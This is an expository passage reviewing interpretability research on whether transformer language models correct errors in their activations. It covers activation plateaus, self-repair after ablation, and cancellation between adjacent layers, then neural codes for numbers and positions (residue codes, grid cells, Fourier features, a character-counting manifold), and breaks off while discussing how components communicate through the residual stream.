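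Another test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was nearly straight in networks with random weights and became steeper with training. Larger models had steeper curves. Moving in a straight line between two activations can create a mild jump by itself. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, the normalised activation turns twice as fast in the middle as at the ends. The untrained networks serve as a control for this effect, and their nearly straight curves indicate that normalisation contributes little here.

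These curves partly match the prediction that an activation should switch codewords about halfway to its neighbour. But which prompt is labelled A is largely arbitrary, so the average jump would fall near the middle even if no decoder existed. A stronger test would be to predict where the jump occurs for a particular pair of prompts.

The permitted states could be tokens. Just after the first layer, the last token's activation probably depends mostly on which token it is. OLMo, one of the two model families, has 50,304 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits, while the layer has thousands of dimensions. Later layers might identify the last token from this activation. However, "mist" and "dust" are also different tokens, and the transition between them was gradual. Janiak and colleagues found less contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs in larger models, which they attribute to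 more precise predictions. It is unclear what the regions represent, but they don't correspond to single activations.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced where the jumps arise in GPT-2 Large. They measured where each layer's activations lay relative to the two endpoints, and found that every additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. Because the activations moved closer to one endpoint or the other, insensitivity in the output layer alone would not explain this pattern. Freezing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which apply weighted sums and a nonlinear function to each token position separately, eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention heads had little effect. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

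Together, these experiments suggest that trained models shrink differences between activations in the same region relative to differences between regions. A decoder would do this, but so would a classifier. To call it error correction, we need to know that the differences within a region are errors rather than information the model has finished using.

### Whether feature directions are special

Hänni and colleagues constructed correction layers that respond to a feature but suppress small amounts of interference spread over many features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for this behaviour in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at the second layer in two directions at once and measured the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold.

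If s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the push along the two directions, and t₁ and t₂ are the sizes that would cross the threshold separately, they assume that the boundary follows

(s₁/t₁)^p + (s₂/t₂)^p = 1.

With p = 2, an even mixture of the two directions crosses the threshold at the same rescaled length as either direction alone. A higher p means that mixtures need a larger push, as they should if each feature has its own threshold:

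| Exponent p | Extra push that an even mixture needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 12% |
| Completely separate thresholds | 41% |

A response with a higher p can single out all the features in superposition, but a response with p = 2 can't, because it has at most as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took 33 candidate features from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and tested pairs of them. In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for these features and 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. Three kinds of control gave medians between 1.97 and 2.02. The most demanding control averaged differences between randomly paired activations, so its directions had the statistics of real activations but no shared concept. The exponent for candidate features stayed above 2 in all six models and when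 the researchers varied the layers, thresholds and response measure.

The prediction could have failed, and the controls are much better than those in the GPT-2 experiments. But the effect is small: an exponent of 2.3 means that a mixture needs only 5% more push. Imperfect estimates of the features could explain some of this. In a toy denoising network, exponents were 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus may reflect general robustness and that the model may map activations back to a curved surface without treating features separately. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with high exponents that didn't behave like features.

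### Where altered activations end up

A model's output can't show whether an altered activation has returned to its original state, so Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed altered activations through Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced the activations' 4,096 dimensions to the two that accounted for the most variation across inputs and layers. They then moved ("teleported") the activation to points on a grid in this plane, usually ten by ten, and tracked its path.

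Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations moved off their original path at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards it. Those moved at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those moved at layer 31 recovered even less, as expected, since no later layers remain to correct them. They interpret the mid-layer recovery as a sign of stable channels that possibly correct errors.

The two-dimensional view limits this conclusion, because altered activations could return to the original path in the plane while remaining far from it in the other 4,094 dimensions. The plane also combines data from all layers, so it may mostly track how activations change with depth. If so, returning to the path means only that the activation again looks typical for its layer. The experiment compared altered paths with the original on only one prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that teleporting may not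 represent how the model responds to subtler changes.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped this response in more detail for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took a circle of activations passing through a real one, ran its points through a few layers, and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. Points near the real activation spread out less than those about 90 degrees away. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them where points spread apart, while two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually did not. The barrier's height separated real from artificial pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

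Artificial activations also tended to shrink at first, whereas real ones grew steadily. After more layers, the artificial ones grew at nearly the same rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement towards natural regions. The result is evidence of contraction towards typical activations, but not of message recovery, because an artificial activation never encoded a particular text and so has no original state to return to.

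Their best evidence that the regions affect the output comes from steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change what a model produces. They used a vector that pushes Llama 3.1 from English towards Chinese, and chose its strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, this reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens to 6.6%. The best fixed strength gave 8.2%, and the ideal strength for every token would have given 3.9%. The map therefore predicted something about the output, although "Chinese" is a broad category and one basin contains many different activations.

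These studies extend the plateau results well beyond GPT-2, but the largest model in them has 9 billion parameters.

### Self-repair after ablation

Adding a vector to a model's activations introduces an error, while deleting a component resembles an erasure. Researchers delete a component, which they call ablation, by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average or with the component's output on another input. In one response, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) named the Hydra effect, later components compensate for a deleted attention layer.

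*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied how models compensate for the deletion of a single attention head, a response known as self-repair. It tested models of several families and sizes on the full range of training text instead of a narrow task. Self-repair was generally incomplete, restoring only part of the head's direct effect on the output. The amount restored varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

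Normalisation can partly offset the loss of a head even if no other component responds to it. Suppose the final activation is (6, 8), where the first number supports the correct answer, and a head supplies 3 of the 6. Normalisation divides by the length, 10, so the support is 0.6. Without the head, the activation is (3, 8), with a length of 8.5. Dividing by 10 would give 0.30, but dividing by the new length gives 0.35, which restores 17% of the lost support. The same rescaling amplifies everything else in the activation, including support for wrong answers.

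Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contribute to self-repair through what they call anti-erasure. Such a neuron normally cancels part of what a head writes, and cancels less once the head is gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes a similar but more general account, in which compensation is a fixed coefficient that is always present. For example, if a head writes 10 units and a later component always subtracts 40% of them, the output receives 6. Deleting the head removes both the 10 units and the subtraction of 4, so the output loses only 6. An observer who expected a loss of 10 would report 40% self-repair, although no component had detected a fault. The paper tested its account on four instruction-tuned models and on a well-studied group of heads in GPT-2 small.

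This account suggests that gradually reducing the head's output would distinguish a counterweight from a standby component. A counterweight would respond in proportion to the reduction from the start, whereas a standby component would do little until the reduction was large.

GPT-2 small has clear redundancy among its attention heads. Three heads, called name movers, do most of the copying when the model has to repeat the right name from a sentence about two people. Eight documented backup heads contribute more when those three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows why the backups are easy to overlook. When it ranked the model's other 141 heads by the effect of deleting each one, a backup outranked a non-backup only 60% of the time, close to chance. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

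A model can respond to damage by increasing backup activity and reducing suppression at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) deleted ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model. As the retrieval signal fell, the backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. Backup heads responded to full deletion, but not when the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to them. The deletion probably affects them through some other component, although the reduced suppression also contributes to the recovery.

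*Simple versus Short* suggested backup heads as its example of error correction. These heads do provide redundancy, but they compensate for errors rather than correct them. A decoder working within its limits reliably restores the message, whereas self-repair is partial on some prompts and excessive on others.

### Layers that cancel their predecessors

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, a paper first presented in 2025, found a kind of correction that occurs when nobody has damaged the model. They defined a layer's contribution cᵢ as everything it adds to the residual stream, and compared adjacent layers by the cosine similarity

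cos(cᵢ, cᵢ₊₁),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They count a value of −0.1 or lower as an instance of the layer correction mechanism.

On about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2. At that value, the second of two equally long contributions cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in the other two model families tested, GPT-2 and Phi. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model, and layers further apart didn't generally oppose each other. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach −0.1, but a typical case looks less extreme in a comparison that accounts for each layer's usual outputs.

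The mechanism develops gradually during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, began to appear at 21% (about half a trillion tokens), and then strengthened. It was more common on tokens whose meaning depends on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 instances across the layers, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". Each additional thousand tokens of context added about one instance per token.

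Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous one by multiplying the previous layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to that contribution increased almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added the missing direction instead of opposing it, especially early in the model. The near-linear response looks more like constant, proportional opposition than a decoder that acts only above a threshold.

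They also measured which parts of a contribution the next layer cancels. If a small push Δ in some direction becomes (1 + λ)Δ after the layer, then λ = −1 means complete cancellation and λ = 0 means no response. For each contribution, they examined the 50 directions in which it was largest, which together accounted for only a little over 15% of its variance. The values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer cancelled some directions and reinforced others. In adjacent layers without the mechanism, the values clustered around 0.

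Patrawala and colleagues explain this with a "propose-and-reject" hypothesis. One layer adds several candidate features, and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones. On the last part of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove two of them. They say they did not test this explanation.

A simpler explanation is that a layer may be moving a feature to a new direction, which requires it to cancel the old direction and write the new one. The two layers' contributions would then oppose each other, and λ along the old direction would be −1, even though the model had lost no information and corrected no error. The method combines each direction's response with its reverse, so a 90-degree rotation of two features gives exactly −1 for both. Ruling this out would require checking whether a decoder can still recover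 the cancelled feature from the next layer.

The mechanism also seems to be distinct from activation plateaus. Janiak and colleagues found stable regions in GPT-2 and Phi, which lack the mechanism. Their one notable exception was Gemma, which has it, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi lack the mechanism. If so, it is missing from the models whose training, according to Marshall and Kirchner's account, should most favour error correction.

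### What would demonstrate a code

None of these results demonstrates an error-correcting code, which requires permitted states, spare dimensions that separate them, and a radius within which the decoder restores the right state. Each requirement has some partial support:

| Requirement | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted states | Stable regions and basins | A list of states, and evidence that differences within a region are errors |
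| Spare dimensions | Directions that the next layer cancels | Evidence that removing them makes the model less tolerant of errors |
| Correction radius | The edges of plateaus | A radius predicted from the distance between states |

A decisive experiment would start with a message whose alternatives we know, such as which of ten cities a text has mentioned. It could proceed as follows:

1. Record activations for each city in many contexts, locate the ten groups and measure the distances between them. This gives a predicted radius for each pair before any perturbation.
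2. Prevent later layers from looking back at the words that named the city. Otherwise attention could fetch the city again, which is retransmission and not decoding.
3. Push activations towards other cities, in covariance-matched random directions, and towards other contexts that mention the same city. Measure the absolute distance to the original path at every later layer.
4. Remove the supposed spare dimensions and repeat the pushes. If they belong to a code, the model should still identify the city without damage, but the radius should shrink.

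Pushing the activation twice would distinguish decoding from insensitivity. Suppose the predicted radius is half the distance to the next city, and we push the activation 30% of the way there at one layer and another 30% several layers later. If the model merely tolerates the first push, the activation will end up 60% of the way there, and the model should switch cities. If the model decodes between the pushes, it will remove the first error before the second push and should keep the right city. But it will also keep the right city if it only halves the first error, because the activation will then end up 45% of the way there. To show decoding, we therefore also need to check that the activation's distance from its original path is close to zero just before the second push.

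## Codes for numbers and positions

Numbers are well suited to testing for error correction because we can list them and calculate the distances between their codewords. Researchers have found codes for numbers and positions in rat brains, large language models, and small networks trained on arithmetic. Several resemble a code that engineers use to correct errors.

### Remainders that check one another

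A residue code represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, called moduli. With the moduli 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the number 52 becomes (1, 2, 3, 8, 0). According to the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two moduli share a factor, every number smaller than their product has its own combination of remainders. These five moduli can therefore distinguish 15,015 numbers.

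Suppose we permit only the numbers from 0 to 104. If two different permitted numbers had the same remainders for three of the moduli, their difference would be a multiple of all three, and so at least 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. But permitted numbers differ by at most 104, so any two of them must differ in at least three remainders. The code therefore has a minimum distance of 3, which is enough to correct one wrong remainder.

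Let noise change the third remainder of 52 from 3 to 5. The only number below 15,015 with the remainders (1, 2, 5, 8, 0) is 6,487, which isn't permitted, so the decoder detects an error. It then ignores each remainder in turn and looks for the smallest number that fits the other four:

| Modulus ignored | Smallest number that fits the rest | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,482 | No |
| 5 | 481 | No |
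| 7 | 52 | Yes |
| 11 | 1,027 | No |
| 13 | 712 | No |

Only one choice gives a permitted number, so the decoder returns 52.

The protection comes from limiting the range. If we permit numbers up to 1,154, the code can detect one wrong remainder but can't correct it. If we permit all 15,015 numbers, it can't detect one either. Engineers are still working on this tradeoff. *Exact Dynamic Range--Robustness Tradeoff for Chinese Remainder Theorem* (2026), for example, covers remainders whose errors have different bounds.

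Residue codes also make addition simple. We add each pair of remainders separately, without carrying, so an error in one remainder doesn't spread to the others.

### Grid cells

A grid cell is a nerve cell that fires when an animal reaches any point on a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Its firing doesn't show which lattice point the animal has reached, but grid cells come in groups with different lattice spacings. Each group gives the animal's position relative to its own lattice, much like the remainder after a division. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) calculated that the groups together can identify positions over a range far larger than any single spacing. A rat needs only part of that range, so the rest could serve for error correction.

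Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) worked out how accurately an ideal observer could read a location from noisy grid cells. They found the code far more robust to noise than known sensory and motor codes, and showed that a simple neural network could correct the errors. Correction matters most when an animal updates its position step by step, because any noise left in one estimate carries over to the next.

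This shows that the code could correct errors, but not that rats use it to do so. Neuroscience News' *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark* summarises a 2015 study by Giocomo and colleagues, in which grid cell error grew with time and distance and encounters with walls corrected it. A wall supplies new information, so this correction differs from decoding, which uses only the redundancy already in the code.

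The study also found that the error was a systematic drift. A residue code can't detect a drift that shifts every group by the same distance, as can happen when an animal overestimates its speed, because the groups still agree on a single, wrong position. In the numerical example, a drift from 52 to 55 gives (1, 0, 6, 0, 3), which is a valid codeword.

### The price of keeping neighbours close

When a residue code fails, the decoded number can be far from the correct one. With only the moduli 3, 5 and 7, an error of 1 in the last remainder turns 52 into 67. Many neurons use a code whose errors leave the decoded value closer to the correct one. Each neuron responds to a limited range of stimuli, called its receptive field, such as a range of angles or a patch of floor, and the set of active neurons is the codeword.

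In *Combinatorial Neural Codes from a Mathematical Coding Theory Perspective* (2013), Curto, Itskov and colleagues tested how well neural codes for angles and for positions on a floor correct errors. They simulated 100 codes of each kind, all with 75 neurons. For every code, they made random comparison codes with the same number of codewords and about the same share of active neurons. They then took 10,000 codewords from each code, switched neurons on or off at random, and applied the best possible decoder.

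Decoding recovered the exact codeword less than 80% of the time at every noise level with the receptive-field codes, but was nearly perfect at low noise with the random codes. Both had the same redundancy, but in the receptive-field codes it was poorly suited to recovering exact codewords. Crossing the edge of one receptive field switches a single neuron on or off, so neighbouring codewords typically differ in just one place.

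Receptive-field codes give similar stimuli similar codewords, so most decoding mistakes land close to the true stimulus and do little harm. In the random codes, the distance between two codewords had almost no relation to the distance between their stimuli, so a wrong answer could be anywhere in the range. When Curto and colleagues counted answers near the true stimulus as correct, the receptive-field codes matched the random codes at a small tolerance. For angles, this was about 5% of the range, roughly consistent with human errors in judging angles, which run from 4 to 12 degrees out of 180.

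Curto and colleagues suggest that a code that preserves relationships between stimuli may correct errors less well as a result. Their comparison probably understates the case for receptive field codes, because the brain may have no practical way to decode a random code. For an artificial network, the comparison suggests that the better code depends on the task. A sum that is off by one is as wrong as a sum that is off by fifty, but a count of the characters in a line of text is still useful if it is off by one.

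### Several frequencies for one sum

In modular addition, a total that reaches n wraps round to zero, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained on this task use waves of three to eight frequencies. For each frequency f, the network places a number x on a circle at the angle 2πfx/n, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In simplified form, the score of a candidate answer c is

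score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n),

summed over the frequencies. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

With n = 59, frequency 1 gives almost the same score to the correct answer and to its neighbours. At frequency 5, the closest rivals are 12 away, because 5 × 12 = 60, which is one more than 59. At frequency 13, they are 9 away. Adding the waves separates the correct answer from all of these rivals:

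| Frequencies | Score of the correct answer | Best wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 1, 5 and 13 | 3 | 2.04 | 0.96 |

McCracken and colleagues describe this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If the modulus n is 66 and the frequency f is 11, all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6 fall on the same point of the circle, so the wave determines that remainder exactly. A prime modulus such as 59 has no frequencies like this, but each wave still picks out a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one number that all the sets share.

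The exact theorem seems to have little effect on what the networks learn. They used exact frequencies more often than others when n was 66, but across 100,000 training runs with n = 91, which is 7 × 13, all frequencies appeared about equally often. The analogy with remainders is also loose, because a remainder leaves several numbers possible, whereas a single wave at n = 59 already identifies the answer, though with a tiny margin. Extra waves mainly widen that margin.

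The theory does make a testable prediction. McCracken and colleagues estimate that about ln n randomly chosen frequencies give an even chance of a margin above 15% of the correct answer's score. Their derivation uses rough approximations, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow logarithmically with n, for values up to 4,999. But networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the table that turns each input into a list of numbers) use about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or more layers reduces this number.

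McCracken and colleagues also tested how much damage a network tolerates. Neurons with the same frequency form a cluster, and the researchers multiplied each weight in one cluster by a random factor. The loss stayed stable even when the weights were typically off by about a quarter. Independent errors in many weights tend to average out within a cluster, so this result doesn't require one frequency to correct another. Deleting either of two four-neuron clusters barely affected accuracy, but those clusters may have contributed little.

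McCracken and colleagues propose in an appendix that deeper networks learn an error-correcting code. They found that these networks used fewer frequencies yet had larger margins, and they attribute the larger margins to later layers repeating the first layer's computation. This is weak evidence for error correction because the networks had no errors to correct. Training favors larger margins even without noise, since they make predictions more confident. Also, if the first layer were damaged, the damage would affect any later layer that repeated its computation.

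### Waves and digits in language models

Language models also use waves for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new examples correctly. They converted the output of each attention and feed-forward block into scores for every possible answer, then split the scores into waves. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, while long waves indicated the answer's rough size.

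To test what the waves do, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the blocks' outputs.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing long waves from the feed-forward blocks produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but ended in the right digit. Removing short waves from attention produced answers that were off by less than 6. In neither case did the remaining waves restore the correct answer, so the two kinds of wave didn't carry enough redundant information to correct each other, and each supplied something that the other lacked.

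The experiment does not show whether the short waves serve as checks on one another, because Zhou and colleagues removed them all at once. The waves do encode overlapping information. Period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, periods 5 and 2.5 give the remainder after division by 5, and period 10 gives the last digit, which already determines the rest. Suppose all four waves have equal strength, each adding at most 1 to a digit's score, and an error flips the sign of the period-2 wave. The correct last digit and the digit 5 away from it then both score 2, and every other digit scores less. Only the waves of periods 2 and 10 distinguish these two digits, and each now gives a higher score to a different one. The short waves can therefore detect this error but not correct it. The long waves might break the tie if they are accurate enough.

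The waves seem to come from pretraining. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but 100% when it started with the number embeddings of a pretrained model. These embeddings already contain waves with the same periods, presumably because decimal numbers are common in text.

Two other studies disagree about the overall shape of the code. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes numbers as points on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced real activations with fitted helices and concluded that models use this shape to add. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) instead finds a separate circle for each decimal digit, with evidence from probes and interventions.

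Both codes give the last digit its own circle, so they predict many of the same errors. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 93% of the wrong sums from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, were off by a multiple of 10. A wave code would produce such errors if the number's size were misjudged, and a digit code would produce them if the tens digit were wrong. The two codes differ more clearly on numbers such as 39 and 40, which are close together on a circle of period 100 but differ in both digits.

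The digit-wise code and the helix also differ in how much error they could correct. In a purely digit-wise code, every combination of digits is a valid number, so changing one digit produces another codeword and the code can't detect the error. The helix has some redundancy because its circle of period 100 already determines the positions on the smaller circles, but a slightly noisy reading of the large circle may not be precise enough to check the last digit.

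### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must compute this count.

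Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Ten features from a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's each responded to a range of counts along the curve, and these ranges overlapped like receptive fields. Two or three features were active at a time, and the ranges were broader at higher counts. Probes trained to read the count were typically off by about 5 characters.

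Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Deleting its dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but hardly affected other tokens. In a second test, Gurnee and colleagues took a line 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for that count, and added the average for a different one. Doing this in just the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

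The curve is a compromise between dimensions and precision. On a straight line, 150 well-separated counts would need activations of very different lengths, which normalisation would then largely erase. Giving each count a perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions and make every wrong count equally far away. An idealised version shows what lies in between. Place the counts around a circle, then add circles that go round two and three times as fast, keeping the total length of the activation fixed:

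| Circles | Dimensions | Distance between adjacent counts | Where the overlap first falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 of the way round |
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.16 | 1/8 |

With six dimensions, adjacent counts are about twice as far apart as with two, so the same noise causes about half the error in the count. But the overlap between counts no longer falls steadily with distance. It turns negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in the model's activations. They identify it with interference between features in superposition.

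Extra dimensions also allow a limited kind of correction. If small noise is equally strong in all six directions, moving an activation to the nearest point on the curve removes about five sixths of the noise's squared size. The remaining sixth lies along the curve and changes the count, so the correction makes the activation cleaner without making the count more accurate. Like the codes that Curto and colleagues studied, the curve keeps errors small but does not eliminate them.

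The model improves its count from layer to layer. An estimate from five attention heads in the first layer accounted for 93% of the variation in the true count, and one from 11 heads in the first two layers accounted for 97%. The second-layer heads combine the first estimate with more information about token lengths, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from redundancy in the first estimate.

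Other heads compare the count with the line width to find how many characters remain. One of them responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but others distinguish the two, and the sum of the heads' outputs has a separate position for every value. Removing a head should therefore make some values ambiguous, just as losing a remainder does in a residue code with no redundant remainders.

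It is unclear how widely this geometry applies. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task with open models and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. The study also found features that peak at particular positions in a line, but their automatically generated descriptions often missed their role in counting. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) covers part of the original work, includes Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a result that conflicts with that work.

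### Corrupting one component

Deleting a component shows whether a network needs it. To test whether the other components can correct its errors, we have to make it encode a wrong value while they still encode the right one. None of these experiments on artificial networks did this, although the wave model could be used to predict the result.

Take n = 59 again, with equally strong waves at frequencies 1, 5 and 13. Suppose we shift the peak of the first wave away from the correct answer and leave the other two alone:

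| Shift of the first wave | Score of the correct answer | Best wrong score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.86 | 2.12 | Correct |
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.41 | Correct |
| 11 | 2.39 | 2.44 | Wrong by 13 |

The two intact waves keep the answer correct until the damaged one shifts by more than 10 places, and then the answer jumps to a distant number. An error-correcting code should have such a threshold, and we can calculate it before the experiment. Sharpening and correcting aren't strict alternatives at the output, because the margin that makes a prediction confident also lets it tolerate a shift. Three waves provide only a little tolerance. To guarantee the right answer however far one wave shifts, the other two would need a combined margin above 2, but frequencies 5 and 13 have a combined margin of only 0.14.

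A model could still answer correctly after a wave is shifted because it is insensitive to the shift. To show that it is decoding, we would need to see later layers bring the shifted wave back into agreement with the others without access to the original numbers.

In GPT-2 XL, the equivalent test is to invert only the period-2 wave. If the four short waves were equally strong and nothing else contributed, the model should assign equal probability to the right answer and one that is off by 5. If it reliably gives the right answer, either the period-10 wave is stronger than the period-2 wave or the long waves are precise enough to distinguish the two answers. Measuring the strength of each wave beforehand would show which explanation to expect.

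## How the parts of a transformer pass messages through the residual stream

To use or correct a number that an earlier layer computed, a later layer must be able to read it. Transformer layers pass these numbers forward through the residual stream, and thousands of senders and receivers share its dimensions.

### Writing by addition and reading through weights

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave the standard account of the residual stream in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because attention heads and feed-forward neurons only add to the stream, the activation x that reaches a layer is the sum of the input's embedding and everything earlier components have added at that token position. *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* notes that we can also view this sum as an accumulation of the model's output, and that the two views are compatible.

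A component reads the residual stream by multiplying the stream's vector, x, by a matrix of weights, R. Suppose an earlier component added Ws to the stream, where s is a short list of numbers it computed and W is its output matrix. The reader receives RWs from that component, plus a similar term from every other earlier component. If RW is zero, the writer can't affect the reader directly, however large its output is. Two components can therefore communicate directly only if the directions one writes to overlap with the directions the other reads from.

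An attention head reads from the residual stream to compute a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position so far. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query and copies their values. An earlier head can influence the query, the keys or the values by writing to the stream. For example, suppose a text mentions "Mrs Brown" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An early head has already added a vector at "Brown" that encodes "the previous token was Mrs". A later head, called an induction head, forms a query for that property, finds the matching key at "Brown", and copies the name into the prediction.

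We can also divide up the attention score. Leaving aside a constant and the normalisation, the score from position i to position j is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M combines the head's query and key weights. If an earlier head added u at position j, its share of the score is xᵢᵀMu. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella look for signals of this kind, low-dimensional parts of an activation that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

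### Scoring how well two components line up

The 2021 framework measures alignment with the composition score,

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Take a stream with four dimensions and a writer that puts one number into dimension 1 and another into dimension 2. Its matrix contains two 1s and otherwise zeros, so ‖W‖ = √2. A reader that picks out two dimensions also has ‖R‖ = √2, and the score depends on which two it picks:

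| Dimensions read | RW | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Two 1s: both numbers get through | √2/2 = 0.71 |
| 2 and 3 | One 1: the second number gets through | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | All zeros: nothing gets through | 0 |

These scores need to be compared with the level expected by chance. Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that C² averages 1/d when the writer's directions are rotated at random in a stream of d dimensions. With four dimensions, the chance level for C is therefore about 0.5, so the reader in the second row is no better aligned than a random one. With the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, it is about 0.036.

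The score reaches 1 only if the writer and the reader use the same single direction. Two heads that matched perfectly across 64 equally weighted dimensions would score 0.125, so a low score can mean either that the heads match poorly or that they match across many dimensions.

### Many writers, few dimensions

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can each write to the residual stream in up to 64 dimensions, and 36,864 neurons, which each write along one direction. That is about 46,000 directions in a stream with 768 dimensions, or 60 per dimension. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) argues that the stream's bandwidth must be in heavy demand because of this imbalance.

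Components only add to the stream, so what one writes stays there until another cancels it. A component can do this by reading a value and writing its negative. For example, if the stream contains 3 units along some direction, adding −3 units frees that direction for a new message. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues reported hints that some heads and neurons do this. Such clearing might also explain some of the cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent layers.

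The count of 46,000 directions overstates the competition, because inactive neurons write nothing and superposition makes room for more messages when few are active at once. Cho and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred bits per activation is for a different quantity, the variety of content that ordinary text produces. The idea of clearing can be tested. If we disable a component that clears a direction, later components that use the same direction for something else should make more mistakes, and restoring only the clearing should remove the extra mistakes.

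Panickssery treats the components as channels and proposes defining messages by what the components read. For each attention head or feed-forward block, she would identify the inputs it operates on and which information it processes or ignores. In practice, one would use the component's gradients to approximate it by a linear map, then look for a smaller map that reads and writes only a few directions but still reproduces most of the component's output on real text. Each component would then have its own list of important directions. Sparse autoencoders instead look for a single list that describes the activations compactly, whether or not any later component reads those directions.

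This would avoid the error that Emneby and colleagues found in the Mess3 network, where regression relied on directions with almost no effect on the output. The weak point is the linear approximation, because a block's gradient describes its response to small changes around one activation. A ReLU that is off at that activation contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a slightly larger change would turn it on.

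### Narrow channels between known heads

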